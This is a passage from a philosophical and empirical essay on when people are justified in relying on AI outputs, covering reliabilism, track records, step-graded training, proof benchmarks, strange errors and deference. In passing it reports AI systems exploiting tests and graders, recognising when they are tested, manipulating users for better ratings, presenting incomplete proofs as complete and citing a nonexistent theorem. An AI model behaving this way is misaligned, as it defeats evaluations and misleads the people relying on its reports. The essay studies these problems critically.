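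Alvarado also argues that an instrument cannot be reliable without certain internal features. A mercury thermometer works because mercury expands steadily as it warms, and expert approval could not replace that property. Durán's microscope example supports Alvarado here, since the laws of optics describe what happens inside a microscope. Durán also lists the choice of a network's architecture among his technical indicators. Computational reliabilism therefore depends on some knowledge of a system's internals, though much less than a full account of every step.

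Alvarado's remaining challenge concerns opacity about errors. Durán quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who says that when a deep-learning system fails, its users cannot tell whether the fault lies in the program, the method or a changed environment. Durán pairs each of these with a type of indicator: a miscalculation with technical performance, a flawed method with scientific practice, and a changed environment with either technical performance or social scrutiny. Alvarado still seems to be right on this point, because the pairing helps only once someone knows what kind of error has occurred, and Pearl's complaint was that users cannot tell.

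### Users and stakes

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, think that Durán and Formanek attached reliability to the wrong thing, because it is people who form beliefs from a computer's output, and different people may form different beliefs from the same output. Their example is a rescue robot from the German research project KIARA, meant to help police and emergency services deal with hazards such as dirty bombs. If its screen shows the label "door, 100%", a novice may take that as beyond doubt, while someone who knows the system's limitations would be more cautious.

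Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose the robot is right 95 per cent of the time about whether something is a door, and three operators differ in how often they overrule it:

| Operator | Overrules correct labels | Overrules wrong labels | Ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Knows the robot's limits | 1% | 60% | 97% |
| Distrusts robots | 10% | 40% | 87.5% |

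The distrustful operator catches 40 per cent of the robot's mistakes and still does worse than the one who never questions it.

Durán has since moved towards this view. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, treat the person and the AI system together as the process that has to be reliable. If the pair has done better in the past than either did alone, they count that as evidence of reliability, though not as proof. Two poor judges can do better together than either does alone and still judge poorly. People also can't assume that the pair will do better. Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2024 review of more than 100 studies, in which people with AI help often did better than people working alone, but on average did not do better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

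Schmidt and Blatt also argue that how often a process must be right to count as reliable depends on the stakes. They borrow the example of a man who wants to pay in a cheque and remembers that his bank opens on Saturdays. If a late payment would cost him a small fine, most people would say he knows the bank will be open on Saturday. If it would be a disaster, they would want him to check the opening hours, although his evidence is the same. By the same reasoning, a map of radiation in a suspected bomb laboratory must meet a much higher standard than most software.

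They are right about what people should do, but it seems clearer to define "reliable" without reference to the stakes. A system that recommends films and one that maps radiation are equally reliable if each is right 97 per cent of the time, though the stakes determine whether 97 per cent is enough. A tester can then measure how often a system is right without deciding how often is enough, and people with different amounts to lose can use the same measurement.

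Most users can't measure reliability, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Developers would have to give the certifiers a "construction model" that lists the system's main parts, the important design choices, the problems they expect and what they have done about them. Citing Alvarado, Schmidt and Blatt argue that a certifier who knows nothing about a system's inner workings has little idea what errors to look for. Certification would also have to cover user training. KIARA's radiation map, for example, is designed for radiation from solid objects, and an operator who doesn't know that might walk into a contaminated room. A certificate can also mislead if the tests behind it are poor, which is a particular worry with systems that can recognise when someone is testing them.

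### A method without a record

Almost by definition, nobody has used an unforeseen method often enough for it to have a track record. The engineer's new code has no record beyond its 200 tests. The AI system that wrote it may have a long record, and she could rely on that instead, but she would have to decide which of the system's earlier programs to count.

Suppose 95 per cent of the programs an AI system writes are correct. Suppose also that 2 per cent of the correct programs use an unfamiliar method, compared with 20 per cent of the incorrect ones, because a program that exploits its tests often looks strange. Out of 10,000 programs, 190 would be correct and unfamiliar, and 100 would be incorrect and unfamiliar, so only about 66 per cent of the unfamiliar programs would be correct. With different numbers, the unfamiliar programs could be correct more often than average. We cannot tell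 which is the case from the overall figure, because it covers programs of every kind, most of which probably use methods that programmers recognise.

She could count only the unfamiliar programs, but there may be very few. If the system has written five and all of them worked, the true failure rate for such programs could still be as high as 45 per cent, because a system with that failure rate would write five working programs in a row about one time in 20.

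Three of OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers have been retracted. That rate, about 0.4 per cent, is low, but it reflects only the errors that someone has found, and readers are probably slowest to find errors in the papers whose methods they understand least.

Durán and Formanek warn that a method that has worked well in one field can cause errors when people use it in another. When conditions change, Durán advises suspending trust until there is evidence that the system still works, and this advice can also be applied to new methods. People can suspend trust without rejecting the output, and rejecting the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture would have been a mistake.

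Someone who always suspended judgement would never adopt anything new, so she also needs a way to build a record. She can start with cases where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice. The engineer might use the new code for internal reports while the old code still produces the customers' bills. After 3,000 reports without an error, she could be fairly confident that the new code fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 reports. The bills may contain inputs that never appear in the reports, such as refunds or foreign currencies, so she would need a separate record for those. The company closes its annual accounts once a year, so her record on that task would grow by only one case a year.

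## Acceptable only if the reasoning is sound

If the engineer's new code produced three thousand reports without an error, she would know that it works on reports, but not why. Suppose it is fast because it assumes that each customer's payments are stored in date order. That was true in all 200 tests and in every report, so the outputs were right. The first time a clerk enters a payment a week late, the code will give that customer the wrong balance. The test scores could not have warned the engineer about this, but a written explanation of the method might have, because she knows that clerks sometimes enter payments late.

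People who apply the last of the five standards think she should wait for such an explanation and accept the code only if the explanation holds up. Their best argument is that a right answer reached for a wrong reason depends on a coincidence, such as payments happening to be in order. When the coincidence ends, the answers become wrong, and a user who doesn't know what they depended on can't predict when that will happen.

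### Clocks, huskies and X-rays

The philosopher Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock, thinking it is going, just when it happens to show the right time. His belief about the time is true, and he may have good reason to trust a clock that has been right for years. But his reasoning includes a false step, that the clock is going, and Russell denied that the man knows the time. If he relies on the clock again fifteen minutes later, he will have the wrong time and may miss his train.

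In 2016 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow, so that it would be right only by coincidence. They used 20 training photos, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students its answers for ten new photos. It was right about eight of them, and wrong about a husky in snow and a wolf without any. Ten students said they trusted it. After the researchers showed them which parts of each photo the classifier had used, only three still did, although its record had not changed. The number of students who mentioned the snow rose from 12 to 25.

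This was a small experiment with a deliberately bad classifier, but a similar fault has occurred by accident in medicine. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American institutions. About 34 per cent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, and about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health did. A network could tell almost perfectly which institution an X-ray came from, partly from the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image. Ranking the X-rays by institution alone would have scored 0.86 on the measure that Wu and Zhang used for their classifier of criminal faces.

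The pneumonia network scored 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.82 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. That is still much better than guessing, so the network had presumably also learned something about lungs. A doctor in Indiana could not have told from any single output whether it was based on the lungs or on the marker.

### Grading the steps

Language models usually write out their steps before giving an answer, so developers can train them on the steps too. (The written steps may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.) Grading the answer is easy because a program can compare it with a reference answer. But a solution with two mistakes that cancel out gets full credit, and training then makes such solutions more likely. To grade the steps, a person reads the solution and marks the first wrong step.

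*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) compared the two approaches on primary-school word problems. One version of the model learned to imitate worked solutions written by people. The other wrote its own solutions and learned from those that reached the right answer, even if the steps were bad. Their error rates on final answers were similar, at 22.3 and 23.5 per cent. But when people checked solutions with right answers, they found a bad step in 11.4 per cent of the first model's and 19.8 per cent of the second's. The first model therefore got about 69 per cent of the problems right with sound steps, and the second about 61 per cent.

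In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The second model worked out six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the correct answer, 12.

The step figures are rough because the checkers often disagreed. The second model's rate of bad steps was 7.9 per cent if both checkers had to object, and 31.7 per cent if one objection was enough.

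Uesato and colleagues also trained graders, separate models that score solutions so that a system can generate many and submit the best. To their surprise, a grader trained only on final answers matched people's verdicts on the steps more often (85 per cent) than it matched the answer labels used to train it (77 per cent). They suspect that spotting a bad step is easier to learn than working out the answer. Their most accurate system, which used such a grader, reduced bad steps to 3.4 per cent and wrong answers to 12.7 per cent.

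Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) tried the same comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems. The grader trained on these labels estimated the chance that each step was correct, then multiplied the chances together to score the solution. A ten-step solution with a 95 per cent chance at every step therefore scored about 60 per cent.

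When the grader trained on steps chose among many solutions to each problem, it picked one with the right answer for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams it scored 72.9 per cent, against 63.8 for a grader trained on answers and 61.3 for taking the most common answer. The two graders had learned from different sets of solutions, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but the grader trained on steps also did better in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both. Lightman and colleagues marked the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so they showed that checking steps is a good way to find right answers but did not measure how many of those answers were reached by sound reasoning.

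Later researchers found ways to label steps with much less human work. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method, in which a program continues a solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If it often does, the step passes. This partly brings back the original problem, because an incorrect step can pass if it often leads to the right answer.

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that existing graders trained on steps also did poorly on problems harder than those in the two standard collections. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a system trained to score well with such a grader can learn to exploit its quirks instead of reasoning better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the learned grader with programmed checks on each step, but these work only for steps whose requirements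 someone can state exactly.

It is also unclear how much of this applies outside mathematics, where a bad step usually makes the answer wrong. Uesato and colleagues point out that in other work a bad step may improve the measured result. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get better ratings from them.

### Proofs as a test

In mathematics, an examiner can grade an answer and the argument for it separately. Suppose a student marks points on a circle and joins every pair with a straight line, so that no three lines cross at the same spot. Two points divide the disc into 2 regions, three points into 4, and four into 8. When asked about five points, she doubles again and correctly says 16. For six points the same reasoning gives 32, but there are only 31 regions. An examiner who asked only for the number of regions with five points would give her full marks. Asking for a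 proof would reveal that she didn't have one.

In March 2025 AI models looked much like this student. They were scoring about as well as top human competitors in contests that mark only the final numerical answer. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave them the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs, within hours of the problems' release. Two experts with olympiad experience marked each problem, for a total out of 42. No model in the first round of grading reached 5 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the team added later, got about 25 per cent. Some models, like the student, assumed that a pattern in small cases would continue.

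The models also nearly always presented their attempts as complete solutions. Petrov and colleagues mention only two exceptions, both by OpenAI's o3. Using AI models as markers did not help much. The human experts gave a model called QwQ 1.2 points on average, while o3-mini gave it 23.8.

One of QwQ's attempts had the opposite fault. It correctly worked out that every even number satisfied a problem's conditions, but gave 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer.

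In November 2025, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, published IMO-Bench, which tests models on answers and proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. It has 400 problems with short answers and 60 that need proofs, half of them basic and half advanced. Experts marked each proof from 0 to 7. These are some of the results, with proofs as a share of the available points:

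| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |

The columns cover different problems, so the gap between 73.1 and 18.6 per cent for Grok 4 is partly due to a difference in difficulty. The order of the models is more informative, because Grok 4 was ahead of GPT-5 on answers but behind it on both kinds of proof. Someone who needed proofs but chose between the two by their answer scores would have picked the model that was worse at them.

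Luong and colleagues had also reworded the short-answer problems, changed their numbers or added irrelevant details, and every model did worse on the altered versions. This drop would be expected if some of the original answers came from memory or pattern-matching, although some of the changes also made the problems harder.

### What counts as basically correct

Unlike Olympiad problems, research problems usually have no known solution. The First Proof project, which a group of mathematicians set up in early 2026, therefore uses questions that mathematicians have answered in their own research but not published. *First Proof* (2026) presented the first ten questions in February as an experiment without formal grading. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American, in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, that the models together solved perhaps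 eight, but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Some of this output had a crucial mistake buried in the middle of a long calculation.

For the second round, in June, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. Two or three referees read each of the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written it (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). They could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. When referees were unsure whether a mistake was minor, the organisers asked whether they were confident that an expert could fix it without anyone needing to review the correction. Referees could not rate a correct proof below "minor revisions" for bad writing alone.

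Seventeen solutions passed, three needed major revisions and 19 were rejected. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. The referees often complained that a solution explained the routine parts at length but rushed the hard part. On one problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the result in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem.

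Problem 5 shows most clearly what a test of answers alone would miss. The task was to determine whether a certain random process can have more than one "invariant measure", roughly a long-run pattern that persists once the process is in it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro correctly answered that it cannot, but one step of its proof needed a fact to hold for every starting point, and the result it cited guarantees that only for almost every one. All three referees rejected the proof, and the organisers thought a non-expert would have had trouble finding the mistake. ProofCouncil, an academic system built mainly on the same model, reached the same answer by a valid argument that differed from the human one, and all three of its referees called the proof essentially flawless.

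The disagreements between referees that the organisers describe were usually between neighbouring grades. Both referees of one solution to Problem 1 thought the mathematics was correct, but one asked for minor revisions because of the wording. The referees of a solution to Problem 8 debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions, because it relied on an unproved claim that they thought was probably true. Because of such cases, Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gave the best system's score as "six or seven" out of ten.

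To test AI graders on these solutions, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) excluded one error-ridden system, then left out more than a third of the remaining solutions because the referees had not agreed on them. Marking seems to be more consistent for competition problems. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had more than one expert mark the same proof from 0 to 7, and the marks were within a point of each other 87.5 per cent of the time.

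AI systems now write proofs very well, and the low scores of March 2025 are only of historical interest. First Proof (2026) reported in October that ProofCouncil had solved nine of the ten problems in the third round, and that GPT-6 Astra, working alone, had solved seven for a total of $36. Every problem was solved by at least one system. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that in the same month OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 major open problems it had given a model.

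*From Solvers to Research* (2026) advises against pooling the third round with the second because the organisers had changed the scoring. A wrong solution could now score below zero, while a blank one scored zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) records that Siege, a system from Anthropic, submitted nothing for five of the ten problems. This left the referees with fewer solutions to check, but only three of the five it submitted were correct.

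Strong systems still make mistakes in their arguments. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI tool for refereeing papers, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. OpenAI's reviewers had missed the mistakes, and outside experts confirmed them. The main conclusions survived revision.

If sound reasoning means that every step is correct, the original papers did not justify accepting those eleven results. The First Proof rule seems more sensible, since it allows mistakes that any expert could fix. But someone has to find a mistake before anyone can judge how serious it is. In another case in the same *Notes*, OSVerify found a major error in a proof, and GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof. Three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

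### When the result can be checked

An unsound method does no harm if a check will catch every wrong output. For example, multiplying Cole's factors would have shown if they were wrong. Uesato and colleagues recommend judging by outcomes wherever a reliable and complete measure is available.

People who insist on sound reasoning should concede the point, but it covers fewer cases than it seems to, because many checks are incomplete. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a contest about formulas for mathematical constants, which anyone can test by calculating both sides to many digits. The contest still required proofs, and with good reason. The number e raised to the power π√163 differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth, so someone who rounded it to eleven decimal places would see only zeros after the decimal point and might conclude that it is whole.

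When the check is itself a complete proof, as in Lean, there is no conflict, because whoever relies on it has sound reasoning for the result, even if the system found the result in a different way.

### Reasons that people cannot state

People often act well for reasons they can't give. Experienced nurses on wards for premature babies sometimes sense that a baby has an infection before blood tests show it. When Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter interviewed such nurses for a study published in 1993, many could not at first say what they had noticed. If those nurses had been required to state sound reasons before acting, they would have had to wait for the blood tests.

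However, someone can have good reasons without being able to state them. When questioned carefully, the nurses described the signs they had responded to, such as changes in a baby's colour, and more than a third of these signs were not in the medical literature of the time. Their judgement was sound even before they could describe the signs, because it depended on the babies' condition. The husky classifier could not explain its outputs either, but it was unsound because it relied on snow.

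This reply preserves the standard but makes it harder to apply. If reasons can be sound without anyone stating them, a doctor who hears a nurse's hunch has no argument to examine. The doctor has to go by how often that nurse has been right, which is the standard of the reliable source.

Mathematicians also rely on hunches, but they don't publish them as theorems. Abouzaid and colleagues quote Henri Poincaré, who wrote that "it is by logic that we prove, but by intuition that we discover". Duede similarly distinguishes discovery from justification, which allows ideas to come from AI as long as they are then justified.

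### Methods that people cannot follow

The more serious objection is that people can approve only the reasoning they can follow, so the standard would rule out the methods most worth having. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design. A developer who knows little about layout can still reward a system for layouts that use less power and space, but judging each step would take detailed expert knowledge.

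Under the instructions in Lightman and colleagues' experiment, labellers had to give a step a negative label unless it was correct, seemed reasonable and contained only easily verified computations. They would have given even a brilliant step a negative label if they could not easily verify it. If Go commentators had graded AlphaGo's moves this way, they might have trained it never to play move 37.

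But people can follow reasoning that is new to them. Nobody had foreseen ProofCouncil's argument for Problem 5, yet three referees could follow and approve it. The standard excludes only arguments that no expert can check or that nobody has written out. Even then, people can suspend judgement about the output and look for another reason to accept it, such as a check or a record.

Doctors prescribed aspirin from 1899 without knowing how it worked, and John Vane worked out its main mechanism only in 1971. Aspirin's record of relieving headaches was enough to justify prescribing it for them, and waiting for an explanation would have left several generations in needless pain. But Vane's discovery that aspirin stops the body from making substances called prostaglandins also explained why it can damage the stomach, because some prostaglandins protect the stomach's lining. Doctors could then expect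 the same damage from new drugs that worked in the same way, before those drugs had any record.

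## Should AI be held to the standard we use for people?

A patient who asks his doctor whether to take aspirin expects more than a right answer. He assumes she believes her advice, has good grounds for it and is competent to give it. He can ask her questions, and if she was careless he can complain to the body that licenses doctors. An AI system may give the same advice, but it is much less clear which of these expectations it can meet, or whether it matters if it can't.

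### What people expect of someone who knows

Philosophers traditionally said that a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. Russell's man with the stopped clock seems to meet all three conditions without knowing the time. Ernest Sosa explains such cases by comparing beliefs to an archer's shots. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if the archer shoots skilfully, and apt if it hits because of her skill. Suppose she shoots well, but one gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. The shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it hit the target only because of the second gust. For Sosa, a person knows something when her belief is true because of her competence. The man read the clock competently, but his belief was true by luck.

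Competence applies to machines fairly easily, since a machine could shoot arrows without believing anything. When the pneumonia network ranked an X-ray correctly because of the metal marker in its corner, the output was accurate but did not come from skill at reading lungs. But people need some idea of what an output depended on to apply Sosa's test, and they may not have one if the system is opaque.

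Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have beliefs and whether it needs them to be an authority. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes two accounts of what makes someone an authority on a subject. The first requires having beliefs and being able to give reasons for one's judgements. The second requires only being better placed than the user to provide reliable information. Lange prefers the second because he finds it compelling that some AI systems already serve as authorities. Anyone who holds the first account will deny this, so his argument is unlikely to persuade them. But the patient doesn't have to settle this question. He cares whether his doctor believes her advice mainly because advice she doesn't believe is probably a lie or a guess, and he can judge a machine's advice by its record instead.

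Unlike an X-ray classifier, a language model can answer questions about its advice. The answers may not describe the computation that produced the advice, but they can still be useful. For example, a patient can ask whether the advice would change if he had a stomach ulcer, then check the answer with a pharmacist.

A machine can't take responsibility for its advice. The philosopher Annette Baier pointed out that people can betray those who trust them, whereas things can only disappoint those who rely on them. If a doctor hides a payment from a drug company, her patient has reason to feel betrayed, and the licensing body can stop her from practising. If a classifier gets the patient's X-ray wrong, he can hold only its makers or the hospital to account.

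### Errors that no person would make

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, argue that even comparing the reliability of people and AI systems is misleading, though reliability seems to be the standard that carries over best because people can count a machine's errors in the same way as a doctor's. They imagine an oncologist who says that a patient is eligible for chemotherapy and an AI system that says she isn't. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the AI in 990. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that the AI's better record doesn't by itself make its claim better justified, because the figures give the number of errors without showing what the errors are like.

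They worry about what they call strange errors. An error is strange if it results from a change in the input that people either don't notice or consider irrelevant, and would strike them as radically wrong once they knew the truth. In a well-known example from 2014, researchers altered a photo of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to people, and a neural network labelled it a gibbon with 99 per cent probability. Similar errors occur with unaltered photos. Today's systems are far better, but the leading models in *Humanity's First Exam* still got some questions wrong that were about as easy as counting coffee mugs.

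The argument builds on Humphreys's objection that some rare errors are serious enough to destroy trust. Humphreys imagined a man called Roger who is nearly always right about whether a photo shows a cube but occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Most people would then doubt that Roger knew what a cube was, even when he was right. They would be more forgiving if he mistook a slightly flattened block for a cube, because they might do that themselves. Rathkopf and Heinrichs think people can usually ignore the nature of an expert's errors because they make similar ones and know roughly what to expect, but they have to find out what kinds of errors a machine makes.

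The oncologist is an awkward example for this argument because the only possible answers are "eligible" and "not eligible", and Rathkopf and Heinrichs themselves doubt that a yes-or-no judgement can be radically wrong. But the AI could still misjudge patients whom no oncologist would. Suppose the oncologist's errors all concern borderline patients, for whom chemotherapy makes little difference, while the AI sometimes classes as ineligible someone who plainly needs it.

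Suppose each of the oncologist's errors causes 1 unit of harm and each of the AI's causes 20 (both figures are invented). Over 1,000 cases, her 50 errors cause 50 units of harm and the AI's 10 errors cause 200, so the hospital should rely on her even though she is wrong five times as often. The AI would be the better choice only if each of its errors caused less than five times as much harm as one of hers.

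These costs don't show whose claim about the present patient is more likely to be true. Suppose the AI and the oncologist make errors independently. In 10,000 cases they will disagree about 590 times, and the AI will be right in 495 of these, or about 84 per cent, and the oncologist in 95. But following the AI in all 590 cases would cost 95 × 20 = 1,900, while following the oncologist would cost only 495. A hospital could therefore reasonably follow the oncologist's advice while believing that the AI is probably right.

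The kind of error a system makes can also help show whether its output is true, if it reveals where the system tends to go wrong. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 patients are clear cases, about whom the oncologist is never wrong, and that all 100 of the AI's errors are among them. The oncologist's 500 errors are all among the other 1,000 patients, about whom the AI is always right. Then the AI is wrong whenever the two disagree about a clear case, despite its better overall record. A hospital that knew this could avoid all errors by following the oncologist in clear cases and the AI in the rest. So Rathkopf and Heinrichs are right that an overall count of errors leaves out something relevant to justification. But the missing information here is how often the AI is right in cases of the same kind, which Buijsman's version of reliabilism already requires.

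Strangeness can even make errors less harmful, because people may notice them. If the oncologist spotted eight of the AI's ten errors before they did any harm, the other two would do 40 units of harm, which is less than the 50 from her own errors. But she can't count on spotting them, because a strange error looks radically wrong to people who know the truth, and a doctor who reads a diagnosis of meningitis may not yet know that the patient has a brain tumour.

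Humphreys suggested accepting a system only if its outputs never differ from the truth by more than a fixed limit, measured on a scale that reflects scientists' judgements of similarity. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that nobody can test every possible input, so nobody can be certain that a system always stays within the limit. They add that the rule would exclude some systems that are more accurate overall than the ones it allowed. In the hospital's case, the rule could mean accepting 40 more errors per 1,000 patients to avoid a few strange errors.

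Strange errors also make it harder to blame anyone. People who cause harm out of ignorance are usually to blame only if they failed to find out something they should have, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that no inquiry could have revealed a strange error in advance. Developers who test carelessly still bear some blame for the ordinary errors they miss. Anyone who knows that strange errors happen also has a duty to allow for them. Because blame is hard to assign, Rathkopf and Heinrichs want schemes that compensate injured patients without first deciding who was at fault.

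### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that neither thermometers nor doctors are a model for relying on AI, although people have long relied on both without understanding them. He is writing about deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. He doesn't doubt that scientists can be justified in relying on it, but he wants to know what justifies them.

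He thinks a good test score is not enough. Training often produces several networks that score equally well on the test data but behave differently in use, so the score can't show which will work well. In many fields, extreme events are also more common than under a bell curve, so even a large test may miss many of the cases that cause trouble.

Some instruments work by a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas, that electron knocks more loose, and the cascade produces a measurable charge. Scientists can rely on such a process without understanding it. Galileo improved his telescopes without knowing the optics behind them, and alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before chemists had the concept of pH. According to Duede, they needed only good reason to think that what they were observing caused the instrument's behaviour. A neural network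 has no such causal connection with the world, because its output is just a mathematical function of its input.

Other instruments carry out a procedure based on theory. For example, a computer simulates a double pendulum by solving its equations approximately. Nobody can check the whole calculation, but scientists know why the method works and under what conditions. With a neural network, they can look up every number in the calculation and still not know what principles, if any, it follows.

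An expert is reliable because she has good reasons for what she says. A physicist may accept a theorem on the authority of mathematicians, but only because some of them have examined the proof. Duede cites the philosopher John Hardwig, who wrote in 1985 that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. Duede argues that even if a neural network had reasons for its output, nobody could evaluate them. Many methods for explaining networks estimate how slight changes to the input would change the output, and scientists don't normally have to work out a colleague's reasons that way.

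Duede's argument is convincing for a network that returns only a label or a number, but weaker for systems that write out arguments. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 5 was a proof, which three referees examined as they would a colleague's. The computation behind the proof was opaque, but so is much of a mathematician's thinking. Because the output contained the reasons for the theorem, the chain of appeals ended with the referees.

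The difference between networks and physical instruments may also be smaller than Duede suggests. Galileo had to test his telescopes to learn when he could rely on them, and scientists can learn a network's limits the same way. But a telescope that works on one star will nearly always work on the next, whereas a network may fail on an image that looks almost identical to one it got right. People therefore have to test a network on many more cases.

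### Is there a double standard?

If people rely on doctors and judges whose thinking they can't follow, it may be unfair to demand more of machines. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worry that regulators expect too much of automated decisions, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out their argument in two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to think they should be more transparent.

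Some psychological research supports the idea that people overestimate how well they understand each other. Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society on research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who found it paradoxical that some American states make companies explain the steps of their hiring algorithms, while judges, recruiters and doctors don't have to explain every decision. Bonezzi's team thinks algorithms bother people more than human decision-makers do because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

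Hill rejects the second premise, which seems the weaker of the two. If judges explain their sentences badly, that is a reason to want better explanations from both judges and machines.

Günther and Kasirzadeh go further in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defending a double standard in which some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Scale is one reason to agree with them. A judge with an odd prejudice affects the few hundred people she sentences each year, and an appeal court may correct her. If all courts used the same program, they would all repeat its mistakes. People also know much more about how judges go wrong than about how programs do.

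Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks that both sides are wrong to compare AI with ordinary people, who can usually explain a decision in terms that others understand. A structural engineer can't explain hers to someone who has never studied engineering, but laypeople are still right to accept her judgement, because institutions train engineers, license them and, if necessary, disqualify them. Ross would allow opaque AI to make decisions that seriously affect people's welfare if no transparent method could do the job as well, and if the benefits of success outweighed both the harm of failing and the harm of not attempting the task.

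Ross's comparison depends on finding a substitute for those institutions, which she admits is difficult. Licensing bodies earned their reputation over a long time, and AI has a short history. She suggests measuring that history in epochs, or complete passes through the training data, because networks have gone through a huge number of them in a decade. This doesn't work, because a student who reads the same textbook a thousand times has not treated a thousand patients. Her better suggestion is to build several models independently, train them on different data and see whether they reach the same decision.

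Experts also differ from opaque systems in a way that Ross's comparison understates. An engineer can explain her judgement to the other engineers who license her. If nobody can follow a system's reasoning, its licensers can judge it only by its results.

### Replacing a person's reasons or adding to them

Some philosophers hold that people should let an authority's judgement replace their own reasons. Lange calls the version of this view for machines AI Preemptionism. The main argument for it is based on track records. Suppose a doctor who is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 disagrees with an AI that is right in 990. She can match its record by always following it, and each time she lets her own opinion influence the decision, she risks making it worse.

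Lange objects that the AI's output may not reflect everything the doctor knows, and that the AI's success may lead her to assume it does. If the output comes without reasons, she ends up with a conclusion she can't explain. Doctors who always defer may also gradually lose the ability to notice when the system is wrong. Lange thinks doctors should treat the output as one reason among others instead of deferring to it.

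If the oncologist adds the AI's output to her own reasons, she should be 99 per cent confident in its answer before she forms a view of the patient, and 84 per cent confident if her own judgement then disagrees, again assuming that the two make their errors independently. She would still accept the AI's answer if she cared only about which answer was most likely, though she might order another test first. If she let the AI's answer replace her own judgement, she would stay 99 per cent confident and expect it to be wrong in about 6 of the 590 disagreements, when it is actually wrong in 95.

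She also has good reason to overrule the AI when it lacks important information that she has, such as a heart condition missing from the patient's records. So for someone who weighs evidence well, adding the AI's output to her own reasons seems better than replacing them with it. But many people don't weigh evidence well, and someone like the rescue robot's distrustful operator would be right more often if she stopped consulting her own reasons.

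Lange's own rule falls between the two views. The user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders her deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A person or system of comparable reliability disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

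This advice is practical, but it is closer to replacement with exceptions than to weighing every reason, because the user's own reasons matter only when one of the four situations arises. Unforeseen methods also make the rule harder to apply, since a user who can't follow a method may not be able to tell what the system considered.

### AlphaFold and untested predictions

Biologists already use AI outputs in place of experimental findings on a huge scale. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and its shape affects what it does. Finding the shape by experiment is slow and expensive, and by 2020 the main public database held only about 170,000 structures. By 2024 Google DeepMind's system AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared in that year's Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. Researchers have not tested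 most of the predictions by experiment, and nobody knows a general principle of folding from which to derive them.

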